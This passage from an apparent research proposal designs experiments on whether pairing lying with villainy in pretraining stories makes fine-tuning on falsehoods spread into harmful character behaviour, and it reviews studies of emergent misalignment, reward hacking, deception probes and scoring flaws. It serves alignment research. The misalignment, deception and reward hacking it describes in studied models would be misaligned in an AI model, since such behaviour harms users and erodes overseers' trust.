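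Moral endings would be a problem mainly if they appeared more often in some corpora than in others. If the generating model condemned lying only when a villain did it, for example, the coupled corpus would contain 270 condemnations per 1,000 stories and the reversed corpus only 30. Either the lies or the lessons could then explain a difference between the models trained on them. The plan should therefore say whether a story ends with a lesson, and the judge should check that the story follows the plan. For the main corpora, it may be simplest to leave out lessons.

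### Theft and betrayal

Children's stories contain forms of dishonesty besides lying, such as stealing, cheating, breaking promises and betraying friends. These acts usually hurt someone, so most characters who commit them are villains by the definition used here, and rebalancing cannot change that.

Theft could link lying to villainy indirectly, even in the decoupled corpus. A model might represent lying and stealing as similar because both involve secrets, sneaking and getting caught. Fine-tuning on falsehoods could then strengthen dishonesty of every kind, including theft, and so strengthen the villainy that the model associates with theft. The decoupled model would show spillover, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that pairing liars with villains in the stories made no difference.

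The cleanest solution is to leave theft and betrayal out of all three corpora. This would mean dropping the betrayal theme from SimpleStories, although it looks like an obvious place to start. If the stories need theft, lying and honest villains should steal equally often, so that theft isn't correlated with lying. Harmless forms of deception, such as disguises, pranks and bluffing in a game, can stay if heroes and villains use them equally often.

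Training a model on a second decoupled corpus that includes theft would measure the problem directly. If that model shows more spillover than the one trained without theft, the indirect link is real. The result would also matter for existing models, whose pretraining text still includes theft.

### Plots that are harder to predict

Lying heroes and honest villains go against the stereotype. The coupled corpus has 100 such characters per 1,000 stories, the decoupled corpus has 436 and the reversed corpus has 580. If stories about them are harder to learn, the decoupled and reversed models may be worse at writing. A weaker model might show less spillover because it learns the falsehoods badly, or more spillover because its characters behave at random.

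A model trained from scratch starts with no stereotype, so a lying hero doesn't surprise it as it might a reader of ordinary fiction. The decoupled corpus is still slightly harder to predict, because knowing whether a character lies gives no information about their role. In the coupled corpus it gives 0.46 bits, and in the reversed corpus 0.09 bits (a fair coin toss gives one bit). The unavoidable difference is therefore at most about half a bit per story, a tiny part of what a model must predict in 200 words. A larger gap in loss on unseen stories would mean that the writing differs in some other way, perhaps because the generating model wrote unfamiliar plots less naturally.

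The 100-Endings metric from *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures how well a model can anticipate a story's ending as the story unfolds. As a further check, an experimenter could compare the four cells' scores on this metric and replace stories until the scores matched. If the cells still differed in loss, the experimenter could stop each pretraining run at the same loss instead of after the same number of stories, although the models would then have read different amounts of text.

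### Whether the narrator's verdict matters

Even if the plots are balanced, a narrator might add that Sam was wrong to lie. It is unclear whether such a remark changes what a model learns, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that it may have surprisingly little effect.

The researchers wrote documents that reported false claims as fact, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded the text with detailed warnings that the story was fabricated, then fine-tuned a large Qwen model on it. Across six such claims, the rate at which the model's answers treated the claim as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the warnings were left out. The researchers call this negation neglect. When they instead put the same documents in the model's prompt, the rate was 15.3%, so the model could interpret the warnings but learned very little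 from them in training.

Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Naming the real winner helped more, but the rate was still 39.9%. Putting the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked best, bringing the rate down to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The effect also extended to conduct, though not in every model tested. A smaller Qwen model trained on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each preceded by a warning not to imitate it, became misaligned about as often as it did without the warnings.

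If story models learn in the same way, they will learn mostly from what characters do and little from what the narrator thinks of it. Moral endings would then be a less serious confound than they appear, because a closing line that condemns Sam's lie would barely weaken the example of a hero who lies. Adding disapproval also wouldn't fix a badly balanced corpus.

The result may not carry over to a story model. The experiments fine-tuned models that were already pretrained, whereas a story model would see the narrator's remarks throughout pretraining. Ordinary models do seem to learn from their pretraining text that Harry Potter is fictional, so they can't be ignoring every sign of whether a statement is true. In an informal follow-up posted on a forum, gabeorosan reports that attributing a false document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny it, reduced belief considerably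 more than simply stating that it was false. gabeorosan attributes this to models responding better to framings like those in their earlier training. A model pretrained on thousands of stories with moral endings would have seen that framing often.

Some developers already add commentary to pretraining text. Minder and colleagues have a language model write reflections on passages that touch on themes such as violence or deception. They instruct it to vary its tone depending on whether the passage endorses harm or only depicts it. This approach depends on the model being pretrained learning from the commentary as well as the passage.

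Two extra decoupled corpora would be enough to test whether negation neglect also occurs in pretraining. The narrator would condemn every lie in one and approve of every lie in the other, whoever tells it. Like the texts in *Story Imprinting*, the stories consist of dialogue and narration, so an experimenter could keep every spoken word and change only the narrator's remarks. If negation neglect does occur in pretraining, models trained on the two corpora should show about the same spillover after fine-tuning on falsehoods. If the models trained on condemned lies show more spillover, the narrator's judgment can link lying to bad character even when the plots do not.

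## Fine-tuning on falsehoods and measuring the spillover

After pretraining the models on stories, the experimenter has to fine-tune them to state falsehoods. A story model knows very little, so the stories must include any fact that fine-tuning will later contradict. Training GPT-4o to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid contradicts what it learned from many documents. A story model has never encountered the Eiffel Tower, so the same sentence would only be new information.

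### Facts built into the stories

Story models pick up some everyday knowledge. Eldan and Li gave a model with 2.5 million parameters an opening about a girl who gets home very tired. In its continuation she went to bed, while in the continuation from the much larger GPT2-XL she went outside. But everyday knowledge could differ between the corpora by accident, so it is safer to choose a few hundred facts in advance and mention each one equally often in every corpus. Some can be ordinary, such as "snow is cold", and others invented, such as "the baker's door is green". They should all be harmless to lie about, because a character who falsely calls thin ice safe is putting someone in danger.

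Each fact also needs many different wordings. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them to answer questions about some of these people, and tested them on the others. Models pretrained on one biography per person answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, according to a companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023). With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled, models answered 96.6% correctly.

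In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies with models of about 44 million parameters, close to the size of a story model. They tested each fact in a sentence pattern the model had not seen for that person, so that it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. They also calculated the score a model would get by using only how common each answer was, with no information about any individual. The same baseline works for the stories. If a quarter of the doors are green, a model that gives "green" a 25% chance for the baker's door has learned nothing about the baker. The experimenter should keep only the facts that, before fine-tuning, the models from every corpus already recall well.

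The narrator must always get these facts right, but some characters should lie about them. Otherwise the stories would contain only lies about things like who broke a cup, and the model might not treat "snow is hot" as a lie. All three corpora contain the same number of lies, so they can also contain the same number of lies about these facts.

### The fine-tuning sets

The main comparison needs a set of false answers and a set of true answers to the same questions. Four more sets help explain the result. The examples below are invented.

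| Set | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | Tom had played in the snow all day. "Is snow hot or cold?" asked Mia. "Hot," said Tom. | Teaches falsehoods |
| True answers | The same, but Tom says "Cold." | Matched control |
| Honest mistakes | Tom had never seen snow. "Is snow hot or cold?" asked Mia. "Hot," said Tom. | Falsehood without deceit |
| Narrator's errors | Mia went out to play in the hot snow. | Falsehood without a speaker |
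| New facts | "What colour is the new boat?" asked Mia. "Red," said Tom. | Learning without contradiction |
| Honest harm | "Did you take my hat?" asked Mia. "Yes," said Tom, and he threw it in the pond. | Checks that the model can learn harm |

Except in the last set, each scene ends before anyone helps or harms anyone, so it gives no direct evidence of the character's role. The characters' names should vary, or the model might learn only that a character named Tom lies.

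The true and false sets should differ only in whether their answers are true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues copied their instructions for correct mathematics answers word for word into their instructions for wrong ones, so both sets followed the same style rules. They then checked every final number and discarded mislabeled answers. A story experiment can match the sets even more closely by swapping answers between facts. If the false set pairs snow with "hot" and soup with "cold", both sets contain the same words equally often.

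Even a perfectly matched true set is an imperfect control, because the model already knows the true answers and learning them changes it much less than learning false ones. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly corrupted what it knew about the old ones. Characters might therefore turn harmful because fine-tuning had damaged the model. The new facts control for this because the model has to learn them, but they don't contradict what it already knows.

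Results from ordinary models suggest that this control is worth having. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on answers with toilet humour. Neither dataset is harmful, yet 5.9% and 4.5% of the models' coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. We could therefore learn little about lying from a similar rate after training on falsehoods.

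The lies, honest mistakes and narrator's errors can all contain the same false claims. If the model infers a character from what it learns to write, the lies should cause the most harm in the coupled models and the honest mistakes much less. The effect of the narrator's errors is harder to predict, since a small model might not treat the narrator as a person with a character. If all three cause equal harm, the model is probably responding to the false claims themselves.

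The honest-harm set is a positive control, a test in which the effect should appear if the method works. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent misalignment by training a model on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, but the model still became misaligned when it learned to reward hack. As a positive control, they then trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and it expressed those views after learning to reward hack. Such documents could therefore affect later training. In the story experiment, if fine-tuning on honest harm doesn't make characters in new stories more harmful, finding no spillover from falsehoods is very weak evidence that there is none.

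### Measuring harm in new stories

The usual tests for emergent misalignment ask an assistant questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A story model has no assistant in its training data and would probably continue the question as a story. Judge models grade such replies poorly. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on fiction and asked it about scuba diving without training. It replied with a long, surreal monologue about villa keys, bingo chips and an opera-singing regulator. The standard judge marked many such replies as misaligned, although they mostly showed that the model had learned to write fiction.

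Pretrained models without assistant training have a related problem. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a member of the team behind the insecure-code work explains that these models answered ordinary questions with more code after being fine-tuned on code. When the researchers put the questions in a format that resembled the training data, these models were more misaligned than the instruction-trained ones. This is encouraging for the story experiment because it suggests that a model can show the effect without assistant training.

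The natural test for a story model is therefore the opening of a new story. The openings should contain no lies and none of the facts or names from fine-tuning. For each one, the experimenter writes a harmful and a helpful continuation of equal length and calculates how strongly the model prefers the harmful one:

> harm preference = probability of harmful continuation ÷ (probability of harmful continuation + probability of helpful continuation)

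Suppose Ben's coat is stuck on a nail. If the model gives "Sam ripped it apart" a probability of 0.002 and "Sam worked it loose" 0.006, its harm preference is 25%. This measure requires no judge and can detect changes too small to show up in a few hundred finished stories. However, it covers only the continuations the experimenter thought of, and a model may give the word "ripped" a low probability for reasons unrelated to harm. Using several wordings for each opening would reduce that problem.

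In the second measure, the model finishes each story freely, and a judge model records whether the main character harmed anyone and separately rates the story's coherence. Dubiński and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore whether an answer is correct or in line with human values, so a coherent answer from "a mean person" can still score 100. A story judge needs a similar instruction, or it may mark stories about hot snow as incoherent.

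The share of coherent stories matters as well as the harm rate. As Nadaf strengthened a misaligned persona inside a model, measured misalignment rose until the model became incoherent, then fell. Without a coherence score, the fall would have looked like recovery. The coherence threshold made no difference for Nadaf's fine-tuned models, but small story models may become incoherent more easily.

The third measure uses probes to test whether the model represents a character as a villain or a liar before the character acts. The experimenter should train the probes on equal numbers of all four kinds of character, because a probe trained on the coupled corpus without this balancing could classify lying as villainy. Gupta and colleagues found that existing deception probes often respond to sarcasm, wrong-answer games and actors reciting deceptive lines. The lying probe should therefore have to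 distinguish lies from the honest mistakes in the fine-tuning sets.

### Problems with existing misalignment scores

Published rates of misalignment depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs using different judges and different rules for scores that fell exactly on the threshold, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found that 18% of the scenario prompts in DeceptionBench, one of the tests Hu and colleagues used to measure dishonesty, lacked the true answers needed for scoring. The benchmark's creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human judgments.

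Comparisons of misalignment rates depend less on the scoring threshold than the rates themselves do. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that moving the threshold for misalignment between 50 and 90 changed the rates, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same across three tasks and four models. The main result of the story experiment is a comparison, so it should be fairly robust to the choice of threshold. The experimenter should still fix the judge's instructions in advance, repeat the scoring with a second judge and check a sample by hand.

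A comparison can still mislead if one group of models makes more of the mistakes that a judge confuses with harm. Hao and Andrews distinguish a general change of character from two lesser effects: bad behaviour on the training topic, and a tendency to bring that topic or style into other answers. When they told the judge about the training data and asked it to count only a general change, the rates fell. Replying to their post, Betley agreed that the distinction matters most for claims that some models are more misaligned than others. In the story experiment, a character counts towards the spillover only if it hurts Ben, because a character who tells him that his coat is made of soup is repeating the training.

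*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by researchers who created several of the standard datasets, concedes that the field doesn't directly measure how general the misalignment is. It suggests measuring the variety of the misaligned answers. A story experiment could do this by sorting the harmful acts into types, such as breaking things, hitting someone or shutting someone out, and checking whether more than one type increases.

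Domingues and colleagues found that the standard questions can miss a change entirely. Averaged over their eight models, fine-tuning on one set of wrong math answers produced no misaligned answers to the eight usual questions, but the deception score rose 31% of the way to its maximum. This is another reason to record lying and harm separately. They fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so their margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

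### A difference between two differences

The spillover for one corpus is the harm rate after fine-tuning on falsehoods minus the rate after fine-tuning on true answers. The main result is the spillover in the coupled models minus the spillover in the decoupled models. With invented rates:

| Corpus | Harm after falsehoods | Harm after true answers | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 24% | 6% | 18 points |
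| Decoupled | 9% | 6% | 3 points |
| Difference | | | 15 points |

If falsehoods damage every model and make its characters 3 points more harmful, those 3 points appear in both rows and cancel out. The judge's error also cancels out if it overcounts harm by the same amount everywhere. The remaining 15 points are the part of the spillover that depends on which characters lie in the stories.

The subtraction works best when the models start from similar rates. The invented starting rate of 6% assumes openings in which the character already seems kind. A neutral opening could start near 30%, the share of characters in the example corpora who are villains. A rise from 6% to 24% and one from 60% to 78% are both 18 points, but the second covers nearly half of the remaining distance to 100%. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide each rise by the distance between the starting rate and 100%. This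 gives 18 ÷ 94, or 19%, for the coupled models and 3 ÷ 94, or 3%, for the decoupled models. If the two methods lead to different conclusions, the result is unreliable.

The experimenter also needs each model's harm rate before fine-tuning, because part of the 18 points could come from fine-tuning on true answers making the coupled models less harmful.

### Counting models, not stories

A finished story seems like the obvious thing to count. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates, *p* and *q*. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it becomes:

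> stories per group = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

For rates of 10% and 20%, this gives about 196 stories per group, but the formula assumes that the stories are independent, and stories from one trained model are not. If a training run happens to produce a model that writes cruel characters, all 200 of its stories will reflect that accident. Comparing one coupled model with one decoupled model is like comparing two teaching methods by testing 200 pupils from one school for each method, since any difference could come from the schools rather than the methods.

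Naqvi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (stories per model − 1) × share of variation that lies between models

Suppose 5% of the variation lies between models, which here means their underlying harm rates typically differ from the average by about 8 points. With 200 stories per model, the design effect is about 11, so each group needs roughly 2,150 stories from 11 models. Generating 1,000 stories per model would only reduce the number of models to 10. Beyond a few hundred stories per model, more stories add almost no precision, so the experimenter has to train more models.

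The sample size is therefore the number of pretraining seeds. Fine-tuning a single pretrained model many times takes less compute but would miss much of the variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) measured gender bias in systems built on several pretraining runs of BERT, an older language model. The runs' average scores had a spread of 0.11 around a mean of 0.45, compared with an expected spread of about 0.05 if the pretraining run made no difference. Gender bias is an association learned from text, as the link between lying and villainy would be, so the story models may well vary similarly.

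Some runs also fail outright. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight models that differed only in their starting parameters and data order, and three ended up clearly worse at predicting text. The researchers excluded those three on quality alone, using a rule they had set before computing the results of interest. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained models with ten seeds at each of five sizes and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. An experimenter should expect a few failures and decide beforehand how to identify them.

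In the addition tasks that *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines, most runs either clearly succeed or clearly fail, so the average of a few seeds could easily mislead. If spillover behaves like this, an average of 9 points might mean that half the models show 18 and the rest show none. Plotting every run would show the split.

Jose and Stastny show how to analyse such data. They reduced each training run to a single score and used a permutation test, which measures how often randomly reassigning the runs to the two groups would produce a difference at least as large. Their models trained on the documents about acceptable reward hacking scored 0.37 to 0.55, while the comparison models scored 0.25 to 0.36. Four runs in one group and five in the other can be divided in 126 ways, so complete separation gives the smallest possible p-value, 1 in 126, or 0.008. Three runs per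 group can be divided in only 20 ways, which makes the smallest two-sided p-value 0.1, so an experiment with three seeds per corpus cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold with this test, however large the effect.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses three seeds more cautiously. Its 36 models were all pretrained from scratch, with three seeds for each of 12 conditions, and it presents the comparison as descriptive, although a different test gave small p-values. The data stayed the same across seeds, so the spread reflects only the randomness of training. In the story experiment, the stories are also a random sample, so drawing a new set for each seed would guard against a result that depends on the quirks of one set.

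Measuring the main result takes more models than a simple comparison would, because it combines four uncertain rates. If each rate varies between models by 8 points, detecting the 15-point difference takes about ten pretrained models per corpus, each fine-tuned once on falsehoods and once on true answers. Five per corpus would reliably detect only a difference of about 21 points. Both figures are rough. Fewer models would be enough if the rates for the two copies of each pretrained model tend to vary together, as they probably do. A small pilot can estimate this variation, but Naqvi and colleagues advise against using one to estimate the size of the effect.

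### Reading the result

The table below uses invented figures and assumes that the models learned the falsehoods and that the estimates are precise.

| Coupled spillover | Decoupled spillover | Does honest-harm training raise harm? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 0 points | Yes | The spillover depends on the link in the stories |
| 18 points | 9 points | Yes | The link causes about half of it |
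| 18 points | 18 points | Yes | The link between lying and villainy is not the cause |
| 3 points | 18 points | Yes | None of the accounts predicts this, so check the corpora for errors |
| 0 points | 0 points | Yes | Untested: the falsehoods caused no spillover to explain |
| 0 points | 0 points | No | Untested: the model or the measure may be too weak |

A statistically insignificant result doesn't automatically belong in the third row. If the estimated difference is 1 point with a margin of error of 12 points, the link could still account for a large part of the spillover. Showing that the two spillovers are equal requires a narrow margin of error, and probably more models than showing that they differ.

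Even the first row would not show that the model had inferred a character. Gupta and colleagues would require an intervention inside the model to establish that, such as removing the direction that represents villainy and checking whether the spillover disappears while the model still states falsehoods.

If the coupled models show no spillover, the experimenter should find out why before drawing any conclusion. The models may not have learned that liars in their stories tend to be villains, or they may have learned the falsehoods without treating them as lies. The fine-tuning method could also be the cause. Domingues and colleagues found almost no change in Qwen3.8-27B after training on any of their 13 datasets, although the training had converged. They suspect their method, which trains a small set of added parameters, reached too little of that model's unusual architecture. A story model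 is small enough that the experimenter can avoid this problem by updating every parameter.

Longer fine-tuning or falsehoods that look more like stories might then produce a spillover. It is reasonable to adjust the method until the coupled models show one, but the experimenter should do this with models that are not used in the final comparison. Otherwise the chosen settings will partly reflect chance results in the coupled models, and the decoupled models will look safer than they are.

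## Small models trained from scratch on controlled data

Several groups have trained small models from scratch on data they controlled completely. They all used token strings, sums or short factual statements rather than coupled and decoupled stories, but their experiments can still show whether the make-up of pretraining text changes how far the effects of later fine-tuning spread, and whether a small model learns that two habits go together.

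### An artificial language with two answers to every question

Askin and colleagues came closest to the full sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and testing. Their artificial language consists of "steps", which stand for ideas. Each step has its own small grammar that generates several short strings of tokens, much as people can phrase one idea in several ways. The model gets only the strings and has to learn which ones come from the same step.

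A domain is a selection of 16 steps, with rules about which can follow which, that stands in for a subject such as medicine. Each prompt is a random walk through three to six steps of one domain. A task is a rule for choosing an answer from the steps in the walk, and every task has two valid answers, arbitrarily labeled "aligned" and "misaligned". For example, if a walk visits steps 4, 25 and 46, the aligned answer in one task is the last step, 46, and the misaligned answer is the first, 4. The answer uses a newly drawn string for the step, so the model can't succeed by copying.

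The researchers pretrained a GPT-2-small model on a mixture of aligned and misaligned answers, then fine-tuned it on aligned answers in every combination of domain and task. Finally, they fine-tuned it on at most 160 examples of misaligned answers in just one combination, which they call a cell.

The misaligned answers spread to other domains and to another task. In a version of the language with five domains and six tasks, the researchers trained the model, in one domain, to name a step that the walk repeats instead of one that appears once. Misaligned answers to this task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that shared almost no rules with the trained domain. The rate of misaligned answers changed by 59 to 78 points on a task about the most and least frequent steps, but hardly changed on a task about majorities. Very few outputs were incoherent.

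The spread therefore depended more on the task than on the domain. Askin and colleagues found the same in ordinary models trained on harmful advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries. If the fine-tuning scenes all consist of a question and an answer, story openings with the same form may show more spillover than openings that only mention the same things, so a test set should include both.

The effects of fine-tuning on one task also spread to another when the pretraining text had no link between misaligned answers. Each pretraining example had its own random draw between the two answers, so a misaligned answer to one task was no evidence about the answer to the next. The effects may have spread because the tasks share computations, such as counting how often a step appears. Decoupled models in the story experiment could show some spillover for similar reasons.

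The results don't fit another possible explanation, that the model simply lost its alignment training. The pretraining mixture for this version contained 60% misaligned answers, so a model reverting to its pretraining should have drifted towards 60% on every task. Instead, the rate of misaligned answers went well past 60% on some tasks and stayed near zero on others.

The alignment stage may still have contributed in another way. It taught the aligned answer in every cell at once, which could have given the model a single switch between the two kinds of answer. The researchers found something like this switch. When they took one direction in the model's activations from the trained cell and pushed the aligned model along it, aligned answers across all 30 cells fell from 96% to 23%. The story models would not go through an alignment stage, so any switch would have to come from the stories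 or the fine-tuning.

### Making misaligned answers more common

Askin and colleagues then varied the pretraining text, using a larger version of the language with 96 cells in training. They pretrained four models on text in which misaligned answers made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% and 100% of the examples, respectively, and gave each model the same alignment training. They then fine-tuned one copy of each model on misaligned answers to the easiest task and another on misaligned answers to the hardest.

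The easiest task was choosing between the first and last steps. For the hardest, the researchers divided all the steps into two sets, but the text didn't show which set a step belonged to. The aligned answer lists every step in the walk from one set, and the misaligned answer lists every step from the other. A model can learn the sets only from many examples.

| Fine-tuned task | Misaligned answers in other cells, as the pretraining share rose from 32.5% to 100% | The same, relative to the fine-tuned cell |
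|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Stayed between 15% and 18% | Stayed between 27% and 31% |
| Hardest | Rose from about 7% to 15% | Rose from about 20% to 37% |

The paper calls the first measure "cross-domain", but it averages over every cell except the fine-tuned one, so it includes other tasks as well as other domains. The second measure divides that average by the rate in the fine-tuned cell. For the hardest task, the rate in the fine-tuned cell, inferred from these figures, rose only slightly, from about 35% to 41%. Most of the increase in the other cells therefore came from the change spreading more widely, rather than from a stronger change in the fine-tuned cell.

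The researchers suggest that a model must see many misaligned answers to a hard task before it can represent them in a general way. The easy task doesn't require this, because a model learns it well from any mixture. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers trained one model on each mixture, with no repeat seeds or error bars, so some of the difference could be chance.

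The measure also counts any misaligned answers the model already gave before the last stage of fine-tuning. In a separate test on this larger version, the aligned model gave the misaligned answer to the easiest task 22% of the time. But these earlier answers probably don't explain the whole trend. Both copies at each share came from the same aligned model, so the earlier answers should have raised the figures for the easy task too, unless its real spread happened to shrink by a similar amount. Subtracting each model's earlier rate, as the paper does elsewhere, would resolve this.

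Even a firm result would not answer the question about lying and villainy, because the experiment changed how common an answer was but not which other answers it appeared with. The equivalent change to the story corpora would add liars while leaving lying unrelated to villainy, which the corpora's fixed totals rule out. Both answers are also harmless, since they only name the first step of a walk. The experiment can therefore show how a change in behaviour spreads, but not why it would become cruel.

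### Reliable and unreliable agents

In an older experiment, Joshi, Rando and colleagues did change which traits appeared together (*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, 2023). They wanted to know how a model can tell truth from falsehood when its training text mixes the two without labels. They suggested that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model groups these writers into a truthful persona.

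Part of their evidence was an early result similar to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-trained model, on false answers to questions about common misconceptions. On unrelated questions, its share of truthful answers fell from 39% to 10%. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the share to 74%. Wang and colleagues later cited this work as consistent with their findings on personas. The experiment measured only truthfulness, so it can't show whether the model also became more harmful.

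To test where such a persona comes from, Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on arithmetic problems. Each problem begins with a token naming the "agent" who wrote it. The operators are invented symbols with two possible meanings, one of which the researchers designated as true. If a symbol's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a truthful agent given 3 and 2 answers 5, and an untruthful one answers 1. No agent is perfectly consistent, but a truthful agent uses the true meaning at least 80% of the time and an untruthful one at most 20%.

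There were seven agents and four operators. The model saw agents A, B and C use all four operators, but saw D, E, F and G use only the first three. G was truthful on all three, D was untruthful on all three, and E and F were mixed. The test measured what the model predicted when one of these four agents used the fourth operator.

The two versions of the training data differed only in the first three agents. In the first, A and B were truthful on every operator and C was untruthful on all of them, so truthfulness on one operator predicted truthfulness on the others. In the second, each of the three was truthful on two operators, with little overlap between agents.

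With the consistent agents, the model predicted that G would be truthful on the fourth operator and D would be untruthful. This result varied little over ten repeats with different operator definitions. With the inconsistent agents, the predictions showed no clear pattern. The model even predicted that G would be untruthful, apparently because the agent most similar to G in the training data was untruthful on that operator.

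This is the closest thing to a comparison of coupled and decoupled text in a model trained from scratch. It suggests that a very small transformer can learn that one kind of behaviour predicts another and apply this to an agent it has never seen in that situation, but that it no longer does so consistently when the training data stop supporting the link.

By my count, agents A, B and C were truthful in 8 of their 12 combinations with operators in the first version and 6 of 12 in the second, so the versions differed in how many combinations were truthful as well as in which ones. The difference in number can't explain why a single model treated D and G in opposite ways, but it could account for some of the difference in results between the versions.

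To study how the model chose its answer, the researchers also trained probes on its activations just before the answer appeared. The probes predicted both the true and the false answer much better than the answer to an unrelated operation. For truthful and untruthful agents alike, the model seemed to compute both answers and then select one. If story models work this way, fine-tuning on "snow is hot" might change which answer a model selects while leaving "cold" available inside it, which would be a form of belief conflict.

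The main gap is that Joshi and colleagues never fine-tuned their small models, as the second half of the story experiment would require. So nobody knows whether training an agent to be wrong with one operator would have made it wrong with the others, or whether this would have depended on the agents the model had trained on earlier.

### Truth without named speakers

A token that names the agent makes the problem easier than it is in ordinary text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses no such token. Each training sequence contains two statements that pair a subject with an attribute, such as a person with a nationality. Either both attributes are correct or both are drawn at random. A model that detects that the first statement is false can therefore stop assigning high probability to the correct attribute in the second.

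Single-layer transformers learned to separate true statements from false ones in two phases. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. Their activations separated true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time they became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement. A story model might likewise learn that snow is cold long before it learns what kind of character says otherwise, so testing it on facts would not show that it had been pretrained for long enough.

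The result is encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn from a weak regularity. In the main experiment, 99% of the sequences were true, so knowing whether a sequence was true reduced the model's average loss on the last attribute by only about 0.08 bits. The link between lying and villainy is more informative than that in both the coupled and the reversed corpus, although a story model has to find it among many other words.

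Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases when they trained somewhat larger transformers on factual sentences in English. They also found that an existing model, Llama-3-8B, was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones.

They argue that falsehoods cluster in real text as well. In a set of labelled news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This supports their claim less than it seems to, because such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. A strike would be labelled false even in an accurate report that it was called off.

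Like the experiment on the artificial language, this one varied a frequency between runs, in this case the share of true sequences. The two statements in a sequence always matched.

### Changing how well a cue predicts truth

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of varying a correlation. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, and gave a model definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second contradicted them.

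In a second stage of fine-tuning, the model saw only new definitions, each marked with one of the two tags. It absorbed the ones with the reliable tag more, although nothing in that stage rewarded it for doing so. Earlier training had taught it about the two sources, and this changed how it learned from new text.

The researchers then weakened the link between tag and truth while keeping the total number of true definitions the same. As the link weakened, the model distinguished less between the tags, and it treated them alike when each was right half the time. When the first tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it so heavily that it absorbed false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the other.

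This experiment closely follows the logic of the decoupled corpus. One stage of training sets the strength of a correlation, a later stage supplies new examples, and the effect on the later stage disappears when the correlation does. But the model had 2.8 billion parameters and had already been through ordinary pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with a much smaller model trained from scratch, using numbers in place of famous people, and found a weak but statistically clear effect. The tags in that version always predicted truth, so it doesn't show what happens as the correlation weakens.

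The effect also disappeared in some tests when the alias came after the person's name. A model may learn a link in only one direction, which is another reason to put the harm before the lie in half the stories.

### Consistent errors and a flaw in paired comparisons

The form of the falsehoods can matter as much as their number. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from copying the frequencies in the data. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of up to that size assigned no more probability to correct solutions than to wrong ones in the main experiments.

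The lies in the stories should therefore be equally systematic in all three corpora. If villains always said the opposite of the truth while heroes made up something different each time, a model could learn the villains' lies as a rule and treat the heroes' lies as noise. Similarly, fine-tuning on a set in which every answer is an opposite, such as "hot" for snow and "cold" for soup, may teach a model to reverse answers without teaching it to act like a liar.

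Krestnikov also found a flaw in the usual measurement, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. By that measure, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87% of the time. Much of this apparent preference arose because the model divided the rest of its probability among many possible errors, which made each one unlikely on its own.

The harm preference proposed for the story models has the same weakness. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to harm and 50% to help, but divides the harm evenly between ripping the coat, cutting it and throwing it in the mud, and puts all the help on one ending. Comparing only "ripped" with the helpful ending would give a harm preference of 25% when the true figure is 50%. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful endings and all the helpful ones would fix this, and is feasible if the experimenter writes the endings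 from a fixed list.

### What stories can add

Searches in early December 2026 found no study that pretrained models from scratch, varied how strongly two traits were correlated, and then fine-tuned on one trait to see whether the other followed.

| Study | Trained from scratch | What varied in the training text | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askin and colleagues | Yes | How common misaligned answers were | On one cell |
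| Joshi and colleagues | Yes | Whether agents were consistent across operators | None |
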